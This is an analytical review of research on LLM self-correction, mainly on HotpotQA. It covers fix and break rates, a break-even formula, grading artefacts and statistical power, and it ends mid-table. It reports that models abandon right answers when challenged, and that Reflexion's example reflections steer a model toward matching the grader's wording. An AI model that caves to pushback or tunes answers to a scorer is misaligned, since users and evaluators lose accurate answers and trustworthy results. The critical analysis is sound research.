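With open Llama models, the researchers could also examine the network's intermediate layers. They used a probe called the tuned lens, which estimates what answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. The favoured answer switched more often during review than during the first attempt. In Llama 3 8B, the pattern after "Are you sure?" was very similar to the pattern after "You are wrong.", which suggests that the model processed the question much like a flat denial.

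Zhang and colleagues used a second method to measure which part of the prompt most influenced the final answer, removing one piece of text at a time and recording how much the answer's probability changed. The request for review was most often the strongest influence when a model abandoned a right answer, but the original question usually had more influence when the model kept its answer. Repeating the question after the request lowered GPT-3.5's break rate from 34.0% to 23.1% and GPT-4o's from 11.3% to 6.0%.

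How neutral a prompt looks to a person is a poor guide to its effect. On BoolQ, Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt from Huang and colleagues which tells the model to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and to report any serious problems. Accuracy changed by this many points:

| Model | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong." | "Either correct or incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
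| GPT-4o | −4.9 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| o1-preview | −4.9 | −11.4 | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −13.6 |

DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped far more after the even-handed prompt than after a direct statement that the model was wrong. GPT-4o's performance dropped most after the mild question. A result for one prompt and one model is therefore weak evidence of how another pair will perform.

#### Training a model to keep its answer

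Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten yes-or-no examples in which the model answers correctly, is asked to review its answer and repeats it. None of the examples involved HotpotQA, but the training reduced the harm from review there too. GPT-4o's break rate fell from 17.9% to 6.0%, and its accuracy after review rose from 65% to 68%. GPT-3.5's accuracy after review rose from 55% to 59%, still below its 61% before review.

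This is good evidence that some of the damage comes from a habit of changing answers on request, since ten easy examples can't have taught the models the missing facts. It is weaker evidence that the models got better at correcting themselves. Every training example rewards keeping the first answer, so they may have learned to keep it even when it is wrong. GPT-4o's score of 68% is only one question higher than its score without review.

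### Is review better than reasoning carefully the first time?

*CorrectBench*, a larger comparison, gives a more favourable picture of review. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested several methods on about 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks, including HotpotQA. They used human graders and GPT-4o to judge ambiguous answers, so wording probably mattered less than under exact match. Averaged over several models, the HotpotQA scores without outside tools were:

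| Method | What the model does | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | Answers once | 80.76 | |
| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step, then answers | 83.29 | +2.53 |
| RCI | Criticises its answer and improves it | 79.67 | −1.09 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions that check its draft | 83.04 | +2.28 |
| Self-Refine | Gives itself feedback and revises | 85.49 | +4.73 |
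| Reflexion without tools | Reflects and tries again | 69.52 | −11.24 |

Different review procedures had very different effects. Self-Refine raised scores by almost five points, while Reflexion without tools lowered them by more than eleven. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models using Reflexion kept producing wrong answers because they had no tools to supply new information.

The gains are also smaller when measured against chain of thought, which involves no review. Chain-of-Verification scored slightly below chain of thought, and Self-Refine scored 2.2 points above it. Some of the apparent correction may simply be the benefit of more reasoning.

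Liu and colleagues found the same thing on CommonsenseQA. When GPT-3.5 answered without explaining its reasoning, it scored 75.35%. A review in which it reasoned before giving a verdict raised this to 75.92%, exactly what it scored when it reasoned step by step from the start. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer the first time. A partial answer is that the first prompt sometimes doesn't let the model reason before answering.

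A fair comparison should also give both methods the same number of model calls. One round of Huang and colleagues' review takes three calls, and two rounds take five. A researcher could use those calls to generate independent answers and choose the most common one, a method called self-consistency. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that a vote over nine answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0% with the same number of responses. They didn't run this comparison on HotpotQA, where voting would first require a way to recognise differently worded answers as the same.

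Tie and colleagues also measured fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Chain-of-Verification, it fixed 52.1% of its wrong HotpotQA answers, a much higher rate than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. Because Claude had scored 88.29% with the standard prompt, it would fix about six answers in every 100 questions and spoil about six, leaving its score almost unchanged. Tie and colleagues nevertheless describe this as effective correction with little misjudgement.

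### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may already have checked and revised its work before it gives the answer that an experimenter records as its first. If it has, asking it to review that answer measures the effect of a second review. A small gain could mean that the model corrects itself poorly, or that it has already made the corrections it can.

The results so far don't distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues' o1-mini had the lowest break rate of their three models on HotpotQA, but no net gain. Tie and colleagues report that extra review brought reasoning models little benefit and took more time. They attribute this to the checking built into models such as DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1. But on HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3 started at 89.29%, close to the 89.16% of GPT-4o, which they don't class as a reasoning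 model. A high starting score leaves little to correct, whether or not the model checks its work.

These scores come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1-mini, which are several generations old. Current models could fix wrong answers and break correct ones at quite different rates. To measure self-correction in today's reasoning models, a researcher would need to compare the answers they reach partway through their reasoning with their final answers, and count how many of the changes were improvements.

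## When does reflection help, and when does it do harm?

Reflection raises accuracy when a model corrects more wrong answers than it changes from right to wrong. Both counts depend on the model's initial accuracy, because a model that gets most questions right has few answers to correct and many it could make wrong. The same way of reviewing answers can therefore raise accuracy on one set of questions and lower it on another.

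### The break-even point

Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers, *f* the fix rate and *b* the break rate. Accuracy after the review is

*A*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *A*)*f*.

The first term is the share of questions on which the model kept a right answer, and the second is the share on which it fixed a wrong one. Review raises accuracy only if

*f*/*b* > *A*/(1 − *A*).

For reflection to raise accuracy from 80%, the fix rate must be more than four times the break rate. GPT-3.5 started at 26% when Huang and colleagues tested it without documents, and at that accuracy the fix rate only has to be more than about a third of the break rate. The required ratio rises steeply at high accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95% (Reitich, 2026, *Correction and Corruption*). At 95%, a model that changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones loses accuracy even if it fixes every error.

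The formula is only arithmetic, so it holds for any experiment that grades every answer before and after review. It helps explain two HotpotQA results in which accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's o1-mini started at 66%, so it needed a ratio of 1.9 to avoid losing accuracy, and its ratio was 1.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 88%, so it needed 7.5, and its ratio with Chain-of-Verification was 7.8. Claude reviewed its answers far better than o1-mini did, but it also needed a much higher ratio because more of its answers were already correct.

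Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, provides an even sharper contrast, from a test of 29 open models. Two of them fixed the same share of their errors, 35.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, on the GSM8K maths problems, also broke 19.1% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. Llama 3.1 70B, on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, broke only 5.4% and lost 1.1 points. The small model had started at 17% and the large one at 89%. (A score of 17% is oddly low for that model, so some of its "errors" may have been badly formatted answers.)

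Accuracy before and after review isn't enough to work out how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. In Huang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 fell from 49 to 43 right answers out of 100, so it broke six more answers than it fixed. But it could have broken six and fixed none, or broken 49 and fixed 43. Reitich makes the same calculation for GPT-4 on GSM8K, where it fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200. The model broke between eight and 17 answers, and its fix rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

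Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, derive the same threshold and test newer models on two maths benchmarks and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps. Repeated review raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Models lost accuracy unless their break rate was below about 0.5%. When a new prompt told GPT-4o mini to verify its answer first, its break rate fell from 2% to zero, but it corrected few errors. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2.

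### Confidence and critique

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses different names for the same two rates. The Confidence Level (1 − *b*) is the probability that a model's answer is right after review if its first answer was right, and the Critique Score (*f*) is that probability if its first answer was wrong. "Confidence" here refers only to keeping right answers, not to any certainty the model expressed.

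Most of the 11 models that Yang and colleagues tested kept their right answers much more reliably than they fixed their wrong ones. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B kept 91.7% of its right answers and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% but fixed only 23.9%, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

They then tried to change the behaviour of Llama 3 8B through the prompt. One prompt simply asked the question again, one encouraged confidence in the first answer, and one encouraged criticism of it. On BoolQ, where the model started at 62.3%, the results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

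| Prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Encourage confidence | 96.1% | 8.9% | 63.2% |
| Encourage criticism | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% |

Each prompt improved one rate but worsened the other, and neither did better than asking again. The ranking was the same on GSM8K.

Training can improve both rates, but only with the right examples. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on BoolQ in three ways. After training only on examples of keeping a right answer, the model kept 99.1% of its right answers and fixed 1.0% of its wrong ones. After training only on examples of replacing a wrong answer, it kept 1.3% and fixed 98.9%, which on yes-or-no questions means it reversed nearly every answer. After training on a mixture of the two, it kept 83.7% and fixed 57.8%, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.0%.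 The first result adds to the suspicion about the ten examples Zhang and colleagues used to reduce GPT-4o's break rate, because all ten rewarded keeping the answer.

#### What further rounds can add

If the two rates stay the same from round to round, they also determine where repeated review will lead. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy after *t* rounds as

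*A*ₜ = *U* − α^*t* (*U* − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the starting accuracy and *U* is the level that accuracy approaches. In terms of the fix and break rates, *U* is *f*/(*f* + *b*) and α is 1 − *f* − *b*. A model that starts below *U* improves towards it, and a model that starts above *U* gets worse. For o1-mini on HotpotQA, *U* is 66%, exactly where it started, so more rounds at those rates would have changed nothing.

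The rates probably change in practice, because models fix the easiest errors first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a 2026 study of maths problems, found that a DeepSeek model fixed about 20% of its errors in the first round and hardly any more after that, while GPT-3.5 had fixed 68% by the third. The paper attributes this difference to the depth of the errors. Slips in calculation made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often repair a slip by rechecking its work, but it is harder to recover from setting up the problem wrongly.

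The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate models have lower fix rates. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo had a lower fix rate than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K but a much higher one on the exam questions of MMLU (49.6% against 20.5%). If more accurate models do generally have lower fix rates, that is a second obstacle for them, in addition to the higher threshold.

### Four answers, four critiques and one revision

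In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) studied when reflection helps on HotpotQA. They were concerned that asking a model to revise an answer hints that the answer is wrong. So they had GPT-3.5 answer each question four times, without seeing its other answers. The model then critiqued each answer, and answered once more after receiving all four answers and their critiques.

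A control condition, which they call exploration-only, left out the critiques but kept the four answers. This matters because a model that sees four attempts can improve by choosing the most common one, without any reflection. The prompts included the HotpotQA context, so the model had text to check its answers against. Li and colleagues graded the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions by hand, because exact match rejected many correct ones. They also repeated the experiment with two open models:

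| Model | One answer | Four answers, no critiques | Four answers with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.0% | 62.9% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89.8% | 90.9% | 89.2% |

All three models scored lowest with critiques. GPT-3.5 scored 4.6 points lower with them than in the control, a difference too large to attribute to chance on 1,000 questions. Since scores did not fall in the control, the harm must come from the critiques or the requests for them, not from having several answers in the prompt.

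On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract popular misconceptions, reflection raised GPT-3.5's score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. The score was 66.8 with one answer, 60.7 with four answers and 72.8 with critiques. Rereading may help a model detect a myth it has just repeated, as it can help a person. But a more cautious reply could also score higher because it resembles the cautious reference answers.

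The design didn't remove every hint. In the final prompt, the four answers appear as a conversation in which the user keeps asking the same question. With reflection, the user also requests a critique after every answer. A model might take this as a sign that the user is dissatisfied.

An additional experiment suggests that repeated asking alone can lower accuracy a lot. Li and colleagues let GPT-3.5 see its earlier answers before writing each new one. Accuracy without critiques fell from 80.2% to 69.7%. Critiques recovered a little of that loss, with accuracy at 71.9%. They report no significant difference between this design and the main one, but the two no-critique controls differ by 11 points.

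#### When most of the answers are wrong

Li and colleagues sorted the questions by HotpotQA difficulty level and by the share of the model's four initial answers that were correct, to find out which questions benefited from reflection. They used the share of correct answers to measure how well the model understood a question, and they expected reflection to help more when it understood the question poorly.

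There weren't enough easy questions with mostly wrong answers to separate the two factors, so the researchers created more wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote ten false versions of a question's supporting facts, each with one sentence changed, and the model answered from the altered text. For example, one question asks for the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife, the American singer Peggy Seeger. One altered version says she is British, and another says she is French. The researchers mixed such answers with real ones to get ten candidates for each question, then had the model reflect and choose a final answer.

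| Level | With four real answers, reflection helped when | With ten answers, some planted, it stopped helping at |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One of the four was right | About 20% right |
| Medium | None or one was right, and also when three were | About 30% right |
| Hard | Up to three were right | About 50% right |

Reflection helped when most first answers were wrong and did harm when most were right. Li and colleagues conclude that reflection is worth using on questions where the model is unreliable, and that the benefit lasts longer on harder questions.

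Part of this pattern follows from how the questions were sorted. If all the candidate answers are right, any change does harm, and if all are wrong, a change can only help. Even a model that changed answers at random would therefore look harmful on the first group of questions and useful on the second.

The turning points have a similar problem, because picking answers at random could also produce them. Without reflection, GPT-3.5 mostly gave the most common answer among the candidates. With reflection, it did so less often at every level of accuracy, which Li and colleagues interpret as a more sophisticated way of deciding. Suppose instead that the model picked one of the ten candidates at random. When three are right and the other seven agree on a wrong answer, the most common answer is always wrong and a random pick is right 30% of the time. When eight are right, the most common answer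 is always right and a random pick is right only 80% of the time. Random picking therefore does better than choosing the most common answer until the right answer becomes the most common one. That happens when about 50% of the candidates are right if the wrong answers all agree, and at a lower share if they differ, as British and French do.

The turning points are therefore about where they would be if the model picked carelessly among the candidate answers. To show better judgement, reflection would have to beat a random pick among the same candidates, and the study doesn't include that comparison. The results for Mixtral don't settle the matter, because reflection hardly changed how often the model followed the majority and didn't help in most cases.

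The paper is also somewhat unclear about what the critiques in the planted experiment contained. The main text describes pairing the planted answers with the original prompt before asking for reflection, but an appendix describes generating both the answers and the reflections from the altered text. If the appendix is correct, the critiques would tend to justify the planted errors, because the altered text supports them.

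#### What the difficulty levels measure

HotpotQA's difficulty levels mostly reflect the question writers' habits and which questions a 2018 neural network answered correctly. Li and colleagues wrongly describe them as human judgements of question difficulty.

This correction doesn't affect the finding about the share of right answers, because that finding doesn't use the labels. The difference between the three groups of questions also remains, but it may not be caused by how hard the questions are for people. Easy questions mostly need only one hop, which leaves less reasoning to review. The medium set has about twice the share of questions that ask for one entity with several properties. Either of these factors could move a turning point.

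Hard questions make up about 17% of HotpotQA's training data, the only part of the dataset with all three difficulty levels. If Li and colleagues drew their 1,000 questions at random from that data, only about 170 were hard, and these were split into five groups by how many of four answers were right. With groups this small, the odd benefit for medium questions with three right answers out of four could easily be noise.

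#### Deciding when to reflect

Outside a benchmark, a user doesn't know what share of a model's answers is right. Li and colleagues had a model rate its own understanding from −5 to 5 on 20 questions where all ten of its answers were right and 20 where all ten were wrong. It usually gave itself a 4 or 5 on both sets. They suggest instead sampling several answers and asking for reflection only if the answers disagree. This would miss questions on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

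Tianzhu Zhang trained small classifiers to select which answers a model should review, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. On questions about cause and effect, reviewing every answer raised one model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the entire gain was lost when the classifier selected which answers to review. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because some records needed to check that the test data were independent are missing.

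### Answers that are easy to check

Starting accuracy explains why the same rates can help or harm, but not why the rates differ so much between tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the difference depends largely on how easily a model can check an answer. They tested Mistral, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini models on six benchmarks, but not on HotpotQA.

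Their clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them only means going through the clauses one at a time. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across the models, it removed an average of two thirds of the errors, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all questions.

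The review prompt told the model to check every clause, while the first prompt only asked it to analyse the formula and find a solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer instructions and more reasoning. Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with several independent attempts.

They also looked at 23 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each sub-task from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. These are some of the results, averaged over the models:

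| Sub-task | Ease of checking | Reasoning needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Counting objects | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Sorting words | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| SportQA (questions about sport) | 17 | 33 | −2.5 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

The gain from review had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain, at 0.05. This doesn't contradict the break-even formula, which compares models with the same fix and break rates, because those rates evidently varied a great deal across sub-tasks. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, reached the compatible conclusion that models can correct themselves without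 outside feedback on tasks with unusually favourable properties, such as answers that break into separate parts.

Gains on questions that are hard to check should be interpreted more cautiously. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 16.5% to 23.5%. Guessing at random among five options would score 20%. A model that starts below that level can gain by changing its answers at random, even if it can't tell which ones are wrong.

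### Factual questions with and without documents

If the benefit of reflection depends on how easily answers can be checked, reviewing answers from memory should help little with factual questions, because a closed-book model has no text to check them against. Of the sub-tasks, SportQA is probably the closest to this situation, and review lowered accuracy there. The fix rate should be low, as it was for GPT-3.5 in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The break-even ratio is also low when a model starts at 26% accuracy, so review will probably raise or lower accuracy only slightly.

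Giving the model documents should raise the fix rate, because it can check each hop against a sentence. Documents also raise the starting accuracy, and current models score roughly 88% on HotpotQA when they have the evidence. At that accuracy, the fix rate must be more than seven times the break rate for reflection to help. A model that broke 5% of its right answers would need to fix at least 37% of its wrong ones.

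Checking also helps less here than in SAT. A reader confirms that Andrew Wood led Malfunkshun by reading the same sentence that gives the answer, so a model that misread it once may misread it again. Results from tests where the model was given documents fit this less hopeful prediction. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 lost accuracy even though it had the context. In Tianzhu Zhang's tests, review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, whose questions come with a passage, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

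Some HotpotQA questions resemble SAT in that an answer is easier to check than to find. A model may have to consider many players to find the former Pittsburgh Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra", but it can check any one of them against two properties. Review should also catch a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts, such as GPT-3.5's claim that Muse has more members than The Raconteurs. It should help less with chains like the Mother Love Bone question, unless the model rereads the question and checks that its bridge entity fits the description. Testing these predictions would require separate fix and break rates for each kind of question, which none of these studies reports.

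## How much of the result depends on grading and sample size?

The choice of grader can more than triple the apparent harm from reflection. Several of the best-known HotpotQA experiments used only 100 questions, which is too few to detect a change of a few points.

### Exact match against grading by hand

Li and colleagues, who found that critiques lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, scored its answers both by exact match and by hand:

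| Condition | Exact match | By hand | Right answers that exact match rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.5% | 80.3% | 37% |
| Four answers, no critiques | 47.3% | 80.8% | 41% |
| Four answers with critiques | 37.0% | 76.2% | 51% |

The last column is calculated here and assumes that people accepted every answer that exact match accepted. Reflection lowered the score by 13.5 points under exact match and 4.1 under hand grading, so about nine of the 13.5 points seem to come from right answers in the wrong form. The control without critiques lost 3.2 points under exact match but gained half a point under hand grading.

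The paper doesn't specify whether the exact-match scores come from the same 1,000 questions as the hand grading, so the last column is approximate. But scores on two random samples of that size would rarely differ by more than four or five points, which is much less than the gap between the exact-match and hand-graded scores.

The prompts suggest why critiques change the wording. Li and colleagues asked for a short answer without explanation at the start and again at the end, but the request for a critique had no such limit. By the time the model gave its final answer, the conversation contained four critiques, probably in full sentences, and the model may have continued in the same style. The paper prints no reworded answers, so these examples are invented:

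| Reference | First answer | After review | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun, a Seattle rock band | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0.4 |
| American | American | She was an American singer | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0.4 |
| yes | Yes | Yes, both are magazines | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0 |
| Malfunkshun | The band Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun | 0 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |

None of these reviews found or introduced an error, but an experiment that used exact match would record three broken answers and one fixed answer. F1 reduces the penalty for extra words, except on yes-or-no questions.

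Huang and colleagues also used exact match when they found that GPT-4's right answers fell from 49 to 43. If GPT-4 only reworded a few of its right answers, the real drop was smaller than six.

### When rewording counts as a correction

Shinn and colleagues used exact match to decide which questions the model could retry, because free-form answers have long been hard to grade reliably. The model could therefore get credit for a correction just by rephrasing a right answer.

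One trial printed in the paper comes close to this. The question asks what profession the writers John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster have in common. The model failed with "novelist and screenwriter", then passed with "novelist". Its first answer included the right profession but also contained a mistake, since the model had listed only Foster as a screenwriter. It corrected the answer by dropping "screenwriter". In its reflection, the model attributed the failure to assuming that the two men had the same profession, an assumption already built into the question.

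Reflexion's published code includes prompts that teach the model to think about the grader. The code has two sets of worked examples for reflecting on an answer when the evidence is supplied. One set shows three plain errors, such as crediting Einstein with Newton's laws of motion. In the other set, both reflections blame the wording of the answer. One recommends giving Chuck Yeager's full name. The other concerns an award that "The Old Man and the Sea" helped Ernest Hemingway win, and it suggests that "Pulitzer Prize for Fiction" was correct but "may not be the exact answer stored by the grading environment". The passage says that the book contributed to his Nobel Prize, so this reflection misses what looks like a real mistake.

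*MAR* (Ozer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces Reflexion's single reflection with a debate among several critics, each with a different persona, and a judge that combines their advice. The critics are designed to differ in three qualities, one of which is how strictly they aim for "exact compliance with the metric". That is sensible if the goal is a higher score, but it also makes the score less informative about reasoning.

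Much of the gain from oracle feedback could come from rewording answers that were already right. When Yao and colleagues labelled PaLM's errors by hand, 28% of the answers marked wrong that it had given from memory were right but in a different form. If the same share applied to the 51 GPT-4 answers marked wrong in Huang and colleagues' test, about 14 would already have been right, which is more than the ten GPT-4 fixed with oracle feedback. The two models may word answers differently, so this isn't an estimate of how many fixes were real, but it is a reason to check them by hand.

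### Faulty questions and reference answers

Sometimes the dataset is at fault. Another of Reflexion's questions asks for a series of battles for control of New York City and New Jersey, "fought on October 28, 1776 near White Plains". The series was the New York and New Jersey campaign, but the battle fought that day was the Battle of White Plains, so the question confuses the two. The model first named the battle and was marked wrong, then named the campaign and was marked right. It probably read the question more carefully the second time, but a person could defend either answer.

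LlamaIndex, a company that makes software for connecting language models to documents, gives another example in its documentation. The question asks "what New York city" the director of the film "Big Stone Gap" is based in. The model answered "New York City", which got an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.75 because the reference is "Greenwich Village, New York City". The model's answer arguably fits the question better, since Greenwich Village is a neighbourhood.

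Faulty reference answers matter more as models improve. Min and colleagues judged 4% of the bridge questions they read to have a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. If that share holds for the whole set and a model scores 88%, up to four of its 12 errors per 100 questions may be faults in the reference. If the model correctly kept its answers to those four questions, it would appear to have failed to correct a third of its errors. Oracle feedback would push it to change those good answers until they matched the reference.

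### Language models as graders

A language model given the question, the reference answer and the response can accept "Malfunkshun, a Seattle rock band" without human review. Tie and colleagues graded ambiguous answers this way.

A judge that is accurate enough for measuring overall accuracy may still be too unreliable for measuring self-correction. Suppose a model is actually right on 880 of 1,000 questions and changes none of its answers on review. If a judge grades the answers before and after review, with an independent 3% chance of error on each verdict, it will record about 29 fixes and 29 breaks. The total score stays about the same, but the model appears to have a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 3%.

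Giving identical answers the same verdict removes these false changes. It doesn't help with reworded answers, and a judge might prefer longer or more confident answers. Researchers can reduce that risk by hiding which answer came first and having a person check the cases where the judge's verdict changed. Checking only those cases takes less work than grading everything by hand, because most answers don't change.

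### What 100 questions can show

With 49 right answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. GPT-4's accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from 39% to 59%.

Its fall to 43 needs a different calculation, because the model answered the same questions before and after review. Questions on which it was right both times, or wrong both times, don't show whether review helped. McNemar's exact test uses only the others. Let *b* be the number of answers that review broke and *c* the number that it fixed. If review makes no difference overall, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For *b* greater than *c*, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

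*p* = 2 × P(*c* or fewer heads in *b* + *c* tosses).

Researchers commonly treat a result as statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05. Huang and colleagues give only the totals for HotpotQA, but any of these splits would produce a fall of six:

| Broken | Fixed | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.33 |

If review broke six answers and fixed none, for example, *p* is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. A single fix would raise it above 0.05. GPT-4 fixed ten answers when the reference answer was used to decide when to stop, so it probably fixed at least one without it. The fall from 49 to 43 is therefore weak evidence that review did harm on HotpotQA. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their analysis of changed answers because the sample was small, and their broader conclusion rests mainly on the larger benchmarks.

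By the same arithmetic, a net change of five questions or fewer can never reach the 0.05 level, however many answers changed in each direction. The apparent gains of one to five questions that Liu and colleagues found with neutral prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral and Llama are therefore not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's gain of 16 questions is probably too large to be chance.

It also rules out the HotpotQA result in *MAR*. Ozer and colleagues report that their debate raised exact match from 44 to 47. Even if it gained three correct answers and lost none, *p* would be 0.25. They suggest the gain was small because exact match rejects correct answers. That is possible, but the same grader scored both methods. Regrading by meaning might widen the gap or remove it.

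McNemar's test is misleading for oracle feedback. Fixing ten wrong answers and breaking no correct ones gives a *p* of 0.002, but the design made it impossible to break a correct answer. The useful comparison is with retries that get the same feedback but no reflection.

#### Reusing the same questions

Ozer and colleagues also repeated the original Reflexion experiment with GPT-3.5 and a search agent, and accuracy rose from 32% to 44% over five trials. They quote a rise from 34% to 51% for the original, but point out that the original paper is vague about which model produced those figures. Its appendix reports that GPT-3.5 with search rose from 26% to 38%, the same 12-point gain as in the repeat experiment.

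This is more reassuring about the procedure than about HotpotQA as a whole. Like Huang and colleagues before them, Ozer and colleagues used the original study's 100 questions. If that random sample contains unusually many two-option comparisons or ambiguous references, every study that reuses it will have the same bias.

#### How many questions are enough?

The number depends on how often review changes an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Let *d* be the share of questions on which it does so and δ the net change in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 0.05 level, a study needs about

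*n* = 7.85 × *d* / δ².

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, *d* was about 12% for o1-mini and about 20% for GPT-3.5, judging by the models' fix and break rates. At those values, detecting a three-point change would take between 1,050 and 1,750 questions. A study with 100 questions could reliably detect only changes of about 10 to 12 points or more.

HotpotQA's development set has 7,405 questions, so the dataset doesn't keep samples small. Huang and colleagues say they used smaller samples for the more expensive models to save money. Hand grading is also slow, which makes Li and colleagues' 1,000 graded questions unusual. Their sample is about the right size for detecting an effect of three or four points, but it is too small to show whether Mixtral's loss of 0.6 points was real.

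Measuring the fix rate, the share of wrong answers a model corrects, takes an even larger sample when the model is accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct. A model that scores 88% gets about 12 of 100 questions wrong. If it also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, it has to fix about 37% of its errors to break even. At that fix rate, the standard error is 14 points with 100 questions and still more than four points with 1,000.

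### Comparing methods at equal cost

Reviewing answers takes extra model calls, which a researcher could instead use to generate independent answers and take a vote. Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting on GSM8K, where a single answer scored 76.7%. Debate scored higher than that, but voting over the same number of responses scored higher still.

Voting is harder on HotpotQA because the same answer can take several forms. Suppose five attempts give "Malfunkshun", "the band Malfunkshun", "Malfunkshun from Seattle", "Pearl Jam" and "Pearl Jam". Three of the five are right, but a program that counts identical strings will choose Pearl Jam. Grouping answers by meaning requires judging whether differently worded answers match, which is also the difficulty in grading.

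Li and colleagues' control avoids this by showing the model the four answers and letting it decide. They describe this as a form of self-consistency, because the model mostly follows the majority. The control needs five outputs per question and, when graded by hand, beat the version with critiques, which needs nine. But it scored only half a point higher than a single answer. Voting may therefore also help little on HotpotQA when the model has the documents, and it can't correct an error that most of the attempts share.

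Ozer and colleagues' comparison is less even. After each failure, Reflexion writes one reflection, while their system collects a diagnosis from every critic, runs up to two rounds of debate and has the judge write a summary. They don't report a comparison that gives Reflexion the same number of calls. The three extra questions their system answered correctly could therefore be due to the additional computation, or to chance.

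### Applying the fairness criteria

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, the 2024 survey, argues that researchers have disagreed partly because they were testing different claims. It separates three questions and gives requirements for each:

- Can a model improve its best possible first answer by itself? The test must use the same model and the same information for the answer and the review, with a strong first prompt.
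- Can it improve that answer with outside information, such as a search engine? The model must also have had that information for its first answer, as far as possible.
- Is the final result better than other methods would produce? Here the first answer can be weak, but the test needs a strong baseline at comparable cost.

The survey calls a method unrealistic if it relies on information that a user wouldn't have, such as the reference answer, and unfair if the first answer could easily have been better. It would be unfair in this sense to have a model answer from memory and let it search only during review, because it could have searched at the start.

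Applied to the HotpotQA studies, the criteria give the following results. The judgements are made here, except that the survey itself classes Reflexion as unrealistic:

| Study | Works without the reference answer | Strong first answers | Can test the model's own ability |
|---|---|---|---|
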